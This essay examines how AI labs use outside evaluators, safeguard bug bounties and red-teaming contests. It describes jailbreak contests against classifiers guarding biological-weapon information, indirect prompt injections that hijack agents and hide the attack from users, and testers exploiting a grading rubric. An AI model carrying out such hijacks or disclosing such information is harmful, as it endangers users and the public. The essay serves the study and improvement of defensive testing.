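Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident, and so knew how such work was done. OpenAI had since fired Korbak and two other safety employees, which may have affected Korbak's view of the company. But the terms the assessors have published support the criticism.

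Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the limits by saying that assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging the company's safety claims. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Another reason for the limits is probably the concern about trade secrets that Reuters reported, since anyone who can read Slack will see far more than safety research.

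Transluce can judge the quality of a selected set of tests without reading anyone's messages. But finding out whether managers ignored a warning would be very difficult without access to messages or private conversations with staff. A favorable report from the pilot would therefore be evidence about the tests and models it covered, but wouldn't show that OpenAI runs its safety work well in general.

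Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to hire them, but thinks it breaks Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise, which was stronger.

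Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the access that both companies promised. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for such a role and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, get their authority from the law. A fixed-term contract would give METR some protection, especially if it also let METR announce that Anthropic had ended its access early.

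## Designing a bug bounty for model safeguards

A bug bounty needs much less negotiation than METR's agreements did, because the lab publishes the terms in advance. The lab doesn't pay testers for searches that fail, so the rules largely determine who will think a search worth trying.

A bounty is harder to design for model safeguards than for ordinary software. Unlike a password check, which either lets an unauthorized user in or doesn't, a model may give half of a dangerous answer, or give all of it one time in twenty. The lab has to decide in advance how complete and how frequent the dangerous answer must be to earn a payment.

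### Scope

Most public programmes exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on March 25, 2026, offered to pay for reports of hijacked agents, for example when a stranger's text makes someone's AI assistant leak private data (OpenAI, 2026). The company also asked for reports of leaks of its own secrets and ways of evading account bans. It excluded jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find.

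*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI's reason for the exclusion, which is that such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". This is fair, because a programmer can sometimes fix a security flaw in a website in an afternoon, but a lab may have to retrain a classifier to stop one jailbreak, and the new classifier may miss a reworded version.

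Google also refuses to pay for jailbreaks or for false statements by its models, according to the essay. Its highest AI reward is $20,000, for the most serious flaws in its most important products. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, and that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for universal jailbreaks.

These exclusions spare the labs from handling thousands of reports of chatbots swearing. But someone who finds a serious jailbreak in a Google model can't collect a bounty from Google for it, and may post it online instead. The essay argues that labs should at least pay for jailbreaks that produce dangerous information.

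Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks through private programmes with a very narrow scope. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers and extract detailed answers about biological threats. These classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one product, the Codex desktop app. A narrow scope focuses testers on the harm the lab fears most and makes their results easy to compare. But it gives them no reason to look elsewhere. For example, a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT would not have earned this bounty.

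### Who may enter

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* explains that the company started with invited testers so that it could refine its process and respond to reports quickly. The company gave much the same reason nine months later in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

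*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that followed the first announcement. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, experience and ethics, and about 183 actively participated. They ranged from professors and professional red-teamers to motivated newcomers.

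OpenAI picks entrants for its biology bounties from a list of trusted testers and from new applicants. Vetting makes sense when the lab shows entrants questions about biological weapons, but it also shuts out talented people without a track record. The essay suggests letting them prove themselves in a practice environment that contains nothing secret.

Private entry also protects the lab from floods of AI-written reports. A plausible report costs almost nothing to generate with a model, but staff still have to check whether the flaw is real. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after such a flood (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

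Suppose an open bounty receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 2% are genuine, and each report takes half an hour to check. Staff spend 500 hours finding 20 flaws. At $100 an hour, that costs $50,000, or $2,500 per flaw before rewards. If the average reward is a few hundred dollars, the lab spends far more on checking reports than on paying testers.

A lab can reduce this burden without closing the programme. It can limit how many reports each person sends, as Anthropic did in its first test, where testers had one submission and usually one retry. It can also set a fixed test that software grades, so that the software rejects invented reports.

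Free access can also attract people who want to use the model rather than test it. Anthropic first gave its testers API credits, then replaced the credits with a special free version of the model, partly to stop people misusing its platform. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted queries only from users whose requests the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. They suspected that some of the others had joined for free use of Claude.

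### The test to pass

A lab can't try a jailbreak on every dangerous question, so it chooses a few and calls a jailbreak universal if it works on all of them. Anthropic used ten questions in its first test and eight in later ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions, and the GPT-5.5 programme had five.

A prompt is more likely to work on every question if the list is short. If it had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would work on all ten questions 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time. The choice of questions matters as much as the number. In Anthropic's first test, more than 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest.

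OpenAI requires one prompt that gets the model to answer every question, each time from a new conversation and without triggering its moderation. This rewards the kind of jailbreak that would do the most damage if someone posted it, but it poorly represents a patient attacker, who could write a different prompt for each question. In 2025 OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered with several prompts. It dropped that prize in its 2026 terms, leaving only smaller awards at its discretion.

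The lab also has to say how good an answer must be to count. Anthropic counted an answer if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Testers soon found that they could do well by exploiting the scoring, and some submitted very long answers that picked up points through volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was probably the weakest part of the system, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested.

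### Paying every finder or only the first

Before July 2026, OpenAI's published terms for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

| Programme | Top reward | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
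| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | Anyone with a novel universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Anyone with a verified universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, terms of May 2026 | $35,000 | Anyone with a novel universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | $25,000 | The first to succeed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | The first to succeed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | $50,000 | The notice doesn't limit it to the first |

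A single prize limits the lab's bill and encourages testers to report early. But it gives them little reason to continue once somebody has won, even though the safeguards may have several unrelated weaknesses. It also makes entering less attractive, because each tester has to beat the others as well as the model.

Suppose 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of finding a jailbreak that earns a $25,000 bounty. If the lab pays every finder, each attempt is worth $1,250 on average and the lab should expect to pay $25,000 in total. If it pays only the first finder, it has a 64% chance of paying anyone, so its expected total falls to about $16,000 and each attempt is worth about $800. The lab saves about $9,000 on average but may never hear about the second and third jailbreaks.

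If a bounty pays for every finding, testers may submit slight variations of one idea. Anthropic's requirement that a jailbreak be "novel" addresses this. But testers can't see what others have already reported, so an honest tester may spend weeks on a duplicate.

Anthropic has also changed how it pays for partial success, according to Cunningham and colleagues. It raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, cut them for attacks that answered fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each answer at least three quarters as detailed as an unguarded model's. This should encourage testers to finish a promising attack instead of submitting it early, but it is hard on someone who gets five answers out of eight and can't get further.

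### What a chance at the reward is worth

A tester who expects to spend 60 hours on a bounty and has a 5% chance of winning $25,000 would earn $1,250 on average, or about $21 an hour. If the reward were $50,000, the average would be about $42 an hour. In both cases, the tester has a 95% chance of earning nothing.

A tester who values time at $100 an hour needs to earn $6,000 on average for those 60 hours. That requires a 24% chance of winning $25,000, about a 17% chance of winning Anthropic's $35,000, or a 12% chance of winning $50,000. Partial rewards would lower these percentages, and competition for a single prize would raise them.

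In its first test, Anthropic paid about what the 5% example suggests. It paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour. The 90% range for the hours implies between $13 and $29 an hour. Almost $3,000 of the total went to people who answered surveys about their hours. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid most of its GPT-4 testers, the same work would have cost $472,000.

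Many people who can expect $100 an hour elsewhere won't enter without another reason, such as curiosity or early access to a model. Students, hobbyists and people in countries where $20 an hour is good pay are more likely to enter. They may be excellent testers, but a lab that needs virologists would do better to hire them by the hour.

OpenAI's public bounty has paid much less. The essay reports that OpenAI had rewarded six vulnerabilities since July 2025 and that the average payment over the last three months was $250, the minimum, which implies that every payment in those months was $250.

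The July 2025 date looks wrong for the public programme, which OpenAI announced in March 2026. The date may come from OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty*, announced on July 17, 2025, or the programme may have run privately first. The essay gives the GPT-5.5 biology bounty's old $25,000 reward, so it dates from between late April and early July 2026. Six rewards in the public programme's first few months would be less surprising than six in a year. The complaint about $250 payments holds whichever start date is right.

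According to the essay, the most likely explanation for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. Other possible explanations it discusses are that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted and why. The company is more generous with ordinary security flaws, for which the top reward has been $172,000 since November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

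### Proof that the flaw is real

A language model's answers vary, so an attack that works once may fail on the next try. For attacks in which a third party's text takes over an agent, OpenAI pays only if the attack works at least half the time. The essay treats this as a rule for the whole programme, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to such attacks. Elsewhere, as the essay notes, OpenAI accepts less reliable exploits with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result is not "a one-off fluke".

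The essay calls 50% far too high because a terrorist needs a dangerous answer only once. The same objection applies to hijacked agents. If a malicious message works 5% of the time and reaches 10,000 people's assistants, it takes over about 500 of them, and the failures hardly matter to an attacker who can send messages for free.

A lab needs to see a flaw to fix it, and unreliable flaws take longer to reproduce. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. One that works 5% of the time needs 59 tries for a 95% chance. Running that many tries by hand is tedious, but software can do it easily. OpenAI could ask testers for a log of every attempt, including the failures, and pay less for less reliable attacks instead of rejecting them.

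A lab can also require reports detailed enough to follow. In its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic pays nothing for reports its staff can't reproduce. In its later classifier tests, it required testers to document how they had developed each attack and how long it took. Testers aren't paid for this documentation, but without it the lab couldn't tell how many hours a jailbreak took to find.

### Who grades the report

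Anthropic grades reports by its "sole criteria and discretion". In its classifier tests, AI models did most of the scoring. A model without safeguards first answered each question, and other models turned the key facts in its answers into a rubric. A grading model then counted how many of those facts appeared in the tester's answer and compared the score with the unguarded model's.

This method is fast and treats everyone alike, but it measures how much of the model's knowledge got past the safeguards, not how dangerous the answer is. If the unguarded model knows little about a subject, half of its detail may be useless to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader also had trouble telling harmless background from practical instructions.

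Testers in the first round never saw the rubric. After an initial submission, they learned which answers had passed the 50% threshold but not their exact scores. Sharma and colleagues considered even this generous, since a real attacker without scientific training would have no one to tell them which answers were good.

It is reasonable to keep the current rubric secret, because it contains dangerous facts and testers could write answers to fit it. But when Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions, it gave testers the previous questions and their rubrics, and Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions. Any lab that changes its questions can do the same with little extra work.

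Definitions of success can cause as much trouble as scores. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's testing, describes hired experts who tried to get models with safeguards to carry out simulated cyberattacks. The experts reported success in 11 of 22 combinations of task and model. Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had done part of the work with other models that had weaker safeguards or none.

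Anthropic's definition made sense because it wanted to know what its guarded model would do unaided. But a real attacker would use whatever tools were available. In a bounty, a rejection like this could cost a tester thousands of dollars, so the rules should state before testing starts whether testers may use other models.

### Secrecy and the use of testers' data

Both labs require testers to sign an NDA. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's lets testers say that the programme exists and that they took part. They may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, and they may not describe the safeguards, share the questions or name other testers. Neither lab's published terms give an end date for the NDA.

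An NDA has an obvious purpose when the questions concern biological weapons. A jailbreak that one lab has fixed may still work on another lab's model with small changes, so publishing it could do harm. But the NDA also stops the tester from warning the other lab without permission, and a tester who thinks a grade was unfair can't show the evidence to outsiders.

Academics who need publications may decide that a 5% chance at $25,000 isn't worth an NDA that keeps them from publishing their findings for months. A lab could attract more of them by ending the NDA when it retires the safeguard, while keeping the questions and dangerous answers secret. The essay recommends that labs publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, which would also help testers judge whether an idea is worth pursuing.

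Anthropic has far more freedom to use testers' work than the testers do. Its terms let it use, store, share or publish everything they submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation to Participant". Failed attacks are useful too, so a tester who wins nothing may still have helped Anthropic build its next safeguard. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, they used only testers whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers, which suggests that other testers' exchanges had been.

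Some of this work was unpaid from the start. Early in 2025 Anthropic invited more people to challenge its classifiers, as MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reported. That May it opened a public form for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic included a test question in the form and promised successful entrants a reply within seven days, but no money, according to the essay. Its channel for cyber jailbreaks doesn't pay either.

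It seems fair that unpaid testers should at least be able to use the results, and other labs and universities could learn from the data. But a full collection of attacks would include some that still work. A lab could release the failed attacks and hold back the successful ones until its safeguards stop them. Even failed attacks may give an attacker ideas, so someone would have to review them first, but that is less work than the testing.

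### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

The testers in Anthropic's first round submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, so nobody won the full $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nine reports had more than six answers at that level. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five acceptable answers.

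One reported attack seemed to succeed completely because a programming error let the model continue briefly after a classifier had flagged its answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the installation rather than the classifier, but an attacker could have exploited the error either way. The bounty was useful here because it tested the whole system.

The result was less impressive than it seems from the hours spent testing, because the safeguards were too strict to use and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues later built a more practical version, but the testers did not attack it.

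Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems that blocked very few ordinary requests. They counted the high-risk attacks testers found in each system, meaning those that answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last column shows how many attacks answered all eight.

| System | Queries from testers | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
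|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design with separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Checks each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper version with two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version for public use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers found universal jailbreaks once the safeguards were practical. The four against the earlier design took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates, and the one against the second system took 100 hours. At those rates, a $25,000 reward would have been excellent pay for the winners. But most people who searched didn't win, and these figures don't include their hours.

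Testers found one high-risk attack on the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. The system looks like the best of the four, though the evidence is limited. If it had been as weak as the two-stage system, testers sending 198,000 queries would have found no more than one high-risk attack almost half the time. The rules also changed between rounds, with new questions, different rewards and more help for testers.

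Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty with no winner shows only that its entrants failed under its rules and for its rewards. In 2025, Anthropic listed its bounty among the safeguards for its more capable models. It belongs there, but it can't replace tests by well-equipped specialists.

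### Competition from automated testers

Anthropic has since built an automated red-teamer called Anvil, which runs many copies of Claude against a safeguard at once. According to 智东西, people in a recent biology bounty worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more.

Anvil tried to jailbreak three generations of classifiers on the same eight questions, which gave 24 comparisons with human testers. It found more serious jailbreaks than the testers in 23 and matched them in the other. It took one or two days to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that this let Anthropic bring forward a goal it had set for January 2027.

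People still found attacks that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks from both into 54 kinds. Of these, 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample and six only in Anvil's. The attacks unique to people generally scored lower, with a median of 0.38 against 0.65 for those unique to Anvil, but a safeguard team would want to know about 18 approaches that its own tool never tried.

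A bounty that pays only for severity now puts human testers in competition with automated systems that work faster and don't have to be paid. Labs would get more from human testers by paying extra for a kind of attack that their automated systems had missed, even if the first version of it is weak. For this to be fair, a lab would have to keep dated records of what its own systems had found. Otherwise it could reject a report by saying that its systems had already found the attack, and the tester could not check.

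Outside testers can't easily copy Anvil with the ordinary version of Claude. When Anthropic left the safeguards on for the attacking model, the safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions, most of them at the first message. A lab that wants bounty hunters to compete with its own system may have to lend them a less restricted model, which would require much stricter vetting than bounty programs usually do.

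## Running prize contests and working with volunteers

A contest can exclude automated testers. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run 19 public contests on a website called the Arena since September 2024, and its rules have required people to write every attack by hand.

Contests also differ from bounties in having a fixed prize pool and a deadline, so the sponsor knows in advance the most it will pay in prizes. The cost of a bounty depends on how many people find something. Contestants compete for places on a leaderboard by attacking the same models through the same website, which records failed attacks as well as successful ones. The organiser can therefore calculate how often attacks succeed and compare models, whereas a lab with an ordinary bounty sees only the reports people choose to send.

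### The agent contest of 2025

Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a contest from March 8 to April 6, 2025, to test AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a shopping account or a patient database. The institute and OpenAI sponsored it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined as sponsors while the contest was running, according to Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*.

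Three of the sponsors were therefore paying for a test of their own models. To keep the test fair, Gray Swan hid the models' names and warned that it might disqualify anyone who tried to identify them. AI judges graded each attack immediately, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest whose organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a rule that the agent had to follow. In one, a medical assistant was not allowed to show a user another patient's records. New scenarios appeared each week. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, some unreleased, to break the rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour tested.

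The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, which is the share of sessions in which an attack succeeded. One session can include many attempts, and about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Comparing success rates between contests therefore requires knowing whether each rate counts sessions or attempts. The paper also found that attacks hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page, worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

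Many of the 62,000 successful attacks followed a common template and worked on several models with small changes, so they revealed fewer than 62,000 different weaknesses. A lab could therefore learn more from a few hundred well-sorted attacks than from the full list.

After the contest, the organisers made 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark. They ran it on 19 models, including two from outside the contest, and most models broke the rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. The organisers planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private so that labs could not train their models to pass it and criminals could not copy the attacks. The sponsors' money thus paid for a test that could be reused on later models.

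### Who won the money

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the contest's own page, sets out how the company planned to divide the $171,800.

| Prize | Total | Who could win it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most scenarios broken | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of the first two weeks, the top 60 in the third and the top 100 overall |
| Shares for each successful attack | $45,000 | Anyone, in proportion to their successes |
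| First to break one model in all of a week's scenarios | $25,800 | $300 each time |
| Harmless requests that models wrongly refused | $10,000 | $500 each for the top 20 |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 to succeed |

The prize for finding wrongly refused requests is a good idea, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look like the safest in the contest.

The average is about $86 per contestant, below Gray Swan's $100 minimum for payment. The company carried smaller sums over to later contests. In Gray Swan's example, each successful attack would earn a $5 share, so someone with no other winnings would need 20 successful attacks to be paid.

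Most contestants probably won much less than $86. The leaderboards, the newcomers' prizes and the prizes for wrong refusals had 310 places in total. Even if a different person had filled each place, that would be fewer than one contestant in six, and the best contestants surely won several prizes.

The contestants made about 900 attempts each. If each attempt took one minute, the average contestant worked 15 hours and earned less than $6 an hour, compared with roughly $20 in Anthropic's first test of its Constitutional Classifiers. On the same assumption, the sponsors got about 30,000 hours of work for their prize money, which would have bought about 1,700 hours at the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid its GPT-4 testers. Running the website and the models also cost money, but the testing was still very cheap.

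Other contests have had similar averages.

| Contest | People | Prize pool | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, September–October 2024 | 631 | $40,000 | $63 |
| Gray Swan and the UK institute, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | About $86 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | $40,000 | $86 |
| OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge | 5,555 | $500,000 | $90 |

OpenAI split its prize money the most unequally, which its average doesn't show. Ten winners received $50,000 each, and everyone else received nothing. OpenAI received only 207 submissions, so most of the 5,555 people who signed up never finished an entry. Large prizes like these can justify weeks of work on one careful report, while Gray Swan's many small prizes suit people who want to try hundreds of quick attacks in their spare time.

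### Who may use the attacks

Contestants keep their copyright under the Arena's 2025 terms, but by entering they grant Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share their entries "for any purpose". That is broad enough to cover training a model or building a commercial product.

On the 2025 contest page, Gray Swan made a narrower promise, that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". It also told contestants that they were helping the labs secure their models and the UK institute do its research. The promise covers only defences, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan advertises an automated attacker "trained on diverse Arena attack strategies", which it uses to test clients' models. This doesn't break the promise, but a contestant who read it quickly might be surprised that the company sells a product trained on the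 Arena's attacks.

Gray Swan also sells a defence called Cygnal, which its website describes as trained on attacks that work against the latest models. The website doesn't mention whether any of those attacks came from contestants. An organiser can avoid this uncertainty by stating separately in the rules whether it may use contestants' attacks to train defences, to train attackers or to build benchmarks, and whether it may sell the data.

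Contestants keep the right to publish their attacks, which bounty hunters usually lack. In the 2025 contest, they had to keep their attacks private for only 30 days after the contest ended, while the NDAs for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties have no published end date. A student who wants to show an employer what they can do may therefore prefer a contest with a small prize to a bounty with a large one.

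The full set of attacks from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest is hard to get. Gray Swan gave each partner lab the attacks on that lab's own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The British and American government institutes received the full set. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on one open-weight model, none of which worked on the closed models. Outside researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them, but they can't study the attacks in it.

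Some organisers have been more open with their data. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) announced a free jailbreaking game, built with the well-known jailbreaker Pliny and the BASI volunteer community. LMSYS planned to release the data after a short delay. HackAPrompt, another contest organiser, published every entry from a set of challenges named after Pliny. Open data is easier to justify for a game about making a chatbot swear than for a contest about using someone's assistant to steal money.

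### The contests that followed

In the late 2025 contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), contestants had to hijack an agent through material it was reading and keep the user from noticing. In most of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether the agent's final message revealed the attack.

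The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. NIST, the US government's standards agency, stressed in its own account that at least one attack worked on every model.

Real attackers would usually have a harder time than the contestants, who could see the conversation they were interrupting and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets only one chance to influence the agent.

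Contestants kept succeeding at about the same rate until the contest ended. More time would probably have produced more successes, so the final count depended as much on the deadline as on the models. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so the later successes may have been variations on earlier ones rather than new kinds of weakness.

The sponsors OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta also helped to design the scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. Nothing suggests that a lab prepared its model for scenarios it had helped to write, but the possibility is a reason to keep some scenarios from the sponsors until the contest starts. Gray Swan gave each contestant a different set of false names for the models to stop contestants from favouring a lab.

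In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest prize pool yet. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the American developer Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hijacking agents. New scenarios appeared each week until November 2. Reflection entered its own model, Beam, and says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it helped pay for the contest to support the wider safety field and improve future models and safeguards. The contest was more realistic than one that tests a model alone because the targets included the software that connects a model to its tools in real products.

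Kahn wrote the article during the contest, so it doesn't give the results or the number of contestants. If about 3,500 people took part, the average winnings would be $86 per person, the same as in 2025. A larger prize pool raises the average only if the number of contestants grows by a smaller percentage than the pool.

### The NIST exercise

In September and October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise that anyone aged 18 or over living in the United States could join online. 457 people enrolled. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, which people from Humane Intelligence helped to write, the organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers.

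The participants attacked three models in everyday roles. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a trivial harm, but they make a good practice target because anyone can recognise one and publishing the results endangers nobody.

The paper mentions no prize money. The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference that October, where two teams tested office software from four companies. The participants also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful to red-teamers, so the agency got comments on its guidance as well as a list of faults.

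Humane Intelligence ran a third exercise with the Singapore government to look for bias in nine countries and languages. The organisers argue that such events let the public help decide what counts as harm, whereas a lab's own testers might use only the lab's categories. They add that smaller companies get testing they couldn't otherwise afford. These are sensible aims, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks succeeded in any of the three exercises or whether anybody fixed the faults. The paper is therefore better evidence that a government can recruit a varied group of testers than that their work made a product safer.

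### Volunteers who publish jailbreaks unasked

Many people attack models without entering a prize contest. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. A few worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

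Most interviewees were curious or having fun. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" by a question that had started as a passing thought. Many also worried about what the models could do, and one wanted to show the public that Sam Altman did not have the technology under control. The harms they mentioned most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on products built on a language model. Some doubted that rude or offensive answers mattered much.

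Many of them also valued recognition. They liked adding something useful to a public discussion or writing a post that thousands of people read. Money came up less often, though one interviewee said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

They worked as a loose community, copying and improving each other's ideas and taking care to give credit. One of them thought that perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were really active. Companies benefited from the start, because even professional red-teamers in the study used Twitter to build their own collections of attacks.

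Inie and colleagues looked for people who already posted in public, then asked them to suggest others. The sample therefore probably missed people who reported flaws privately to a lab or sold them. The researchers also approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to an interview. Contests with large prizes barely existed then, so people who take up jailbreaking today may care more about money than the 28 interviewees did.

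### How they earn a living now

Nobody seems to have surveyed how well-known jailbreakers support themselves, but a few individual accounts exist. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* describes Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at the games company Blizzard who began attacking models for fun. In almost a year on the Arena, he earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges, or less than $10 a challenge. That total is fine for someone who already has a good salary, but it isn't enough to live on.

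Kahn reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer in Melbourne. Valen Tagliabue, who studied psychology, won HackAPrompt's first contest and went on to a career in red-teaming, according to a profile on HackAPrompt's site. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten of its contestants as contractors and several as full-time staff (Gray Swan, 2025).

These accounts come mostly from organisers and journalists, who choose people who did well. They suggest that a skilled volunteer usually keeps another job or uses jailbreaking to get one. Prizes alone could support very few people. Gray Swan has paid out just over $1 million since September 2024, which would cover about five salaries of $100,000 a year over that period.

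### Variety and skill

Gray Swan argues for open contests on the grounds that people from unusual backgrounds find things that conventional security testing misses (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gray Swan relaunches Arena with USD $300,000 challenge*). The example of the lawyer in Melbourne supports this, as do the 18 kinds of attack that human testers found and Anthropic's Anvil missed. Volunteers who work alone can also publish a flaw that a lab would rather keep quiet.

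Most people in a crowd find nothing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 red-teamers beside its November 2026 contest, of whom 1,179, or about a quarter, had broken a model. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately affected their contest's results, so a sponsor that advertises "thousands of testers" may be relying on a few dozen.

The work is also getting harder. In the first contest, in 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that labs have since made their models much more robust, and that setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. As a result, fewer people are able and willing to do it. If this continues, contests could lose the writers and lawyers who made the crowd valuable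 and end up with the same security specialists a lab could hire.

Gray Swan has tried to prevent this with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a more game-like design. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

A more basic objection is that finding flaws doesn't get them fixed. Sven Cattell founded the AI Village, which helped to organise the public contest at DEF CON in 2023, but Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) quotes Cattell calling red-teaming "B.S." in a report published with the University of Chicago. The report called for a fundamental overhaul of security practices. A sponsor can partly answer this criticism by publishing how many of the attacks still work some months after a contest.

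### Who can afford to take part

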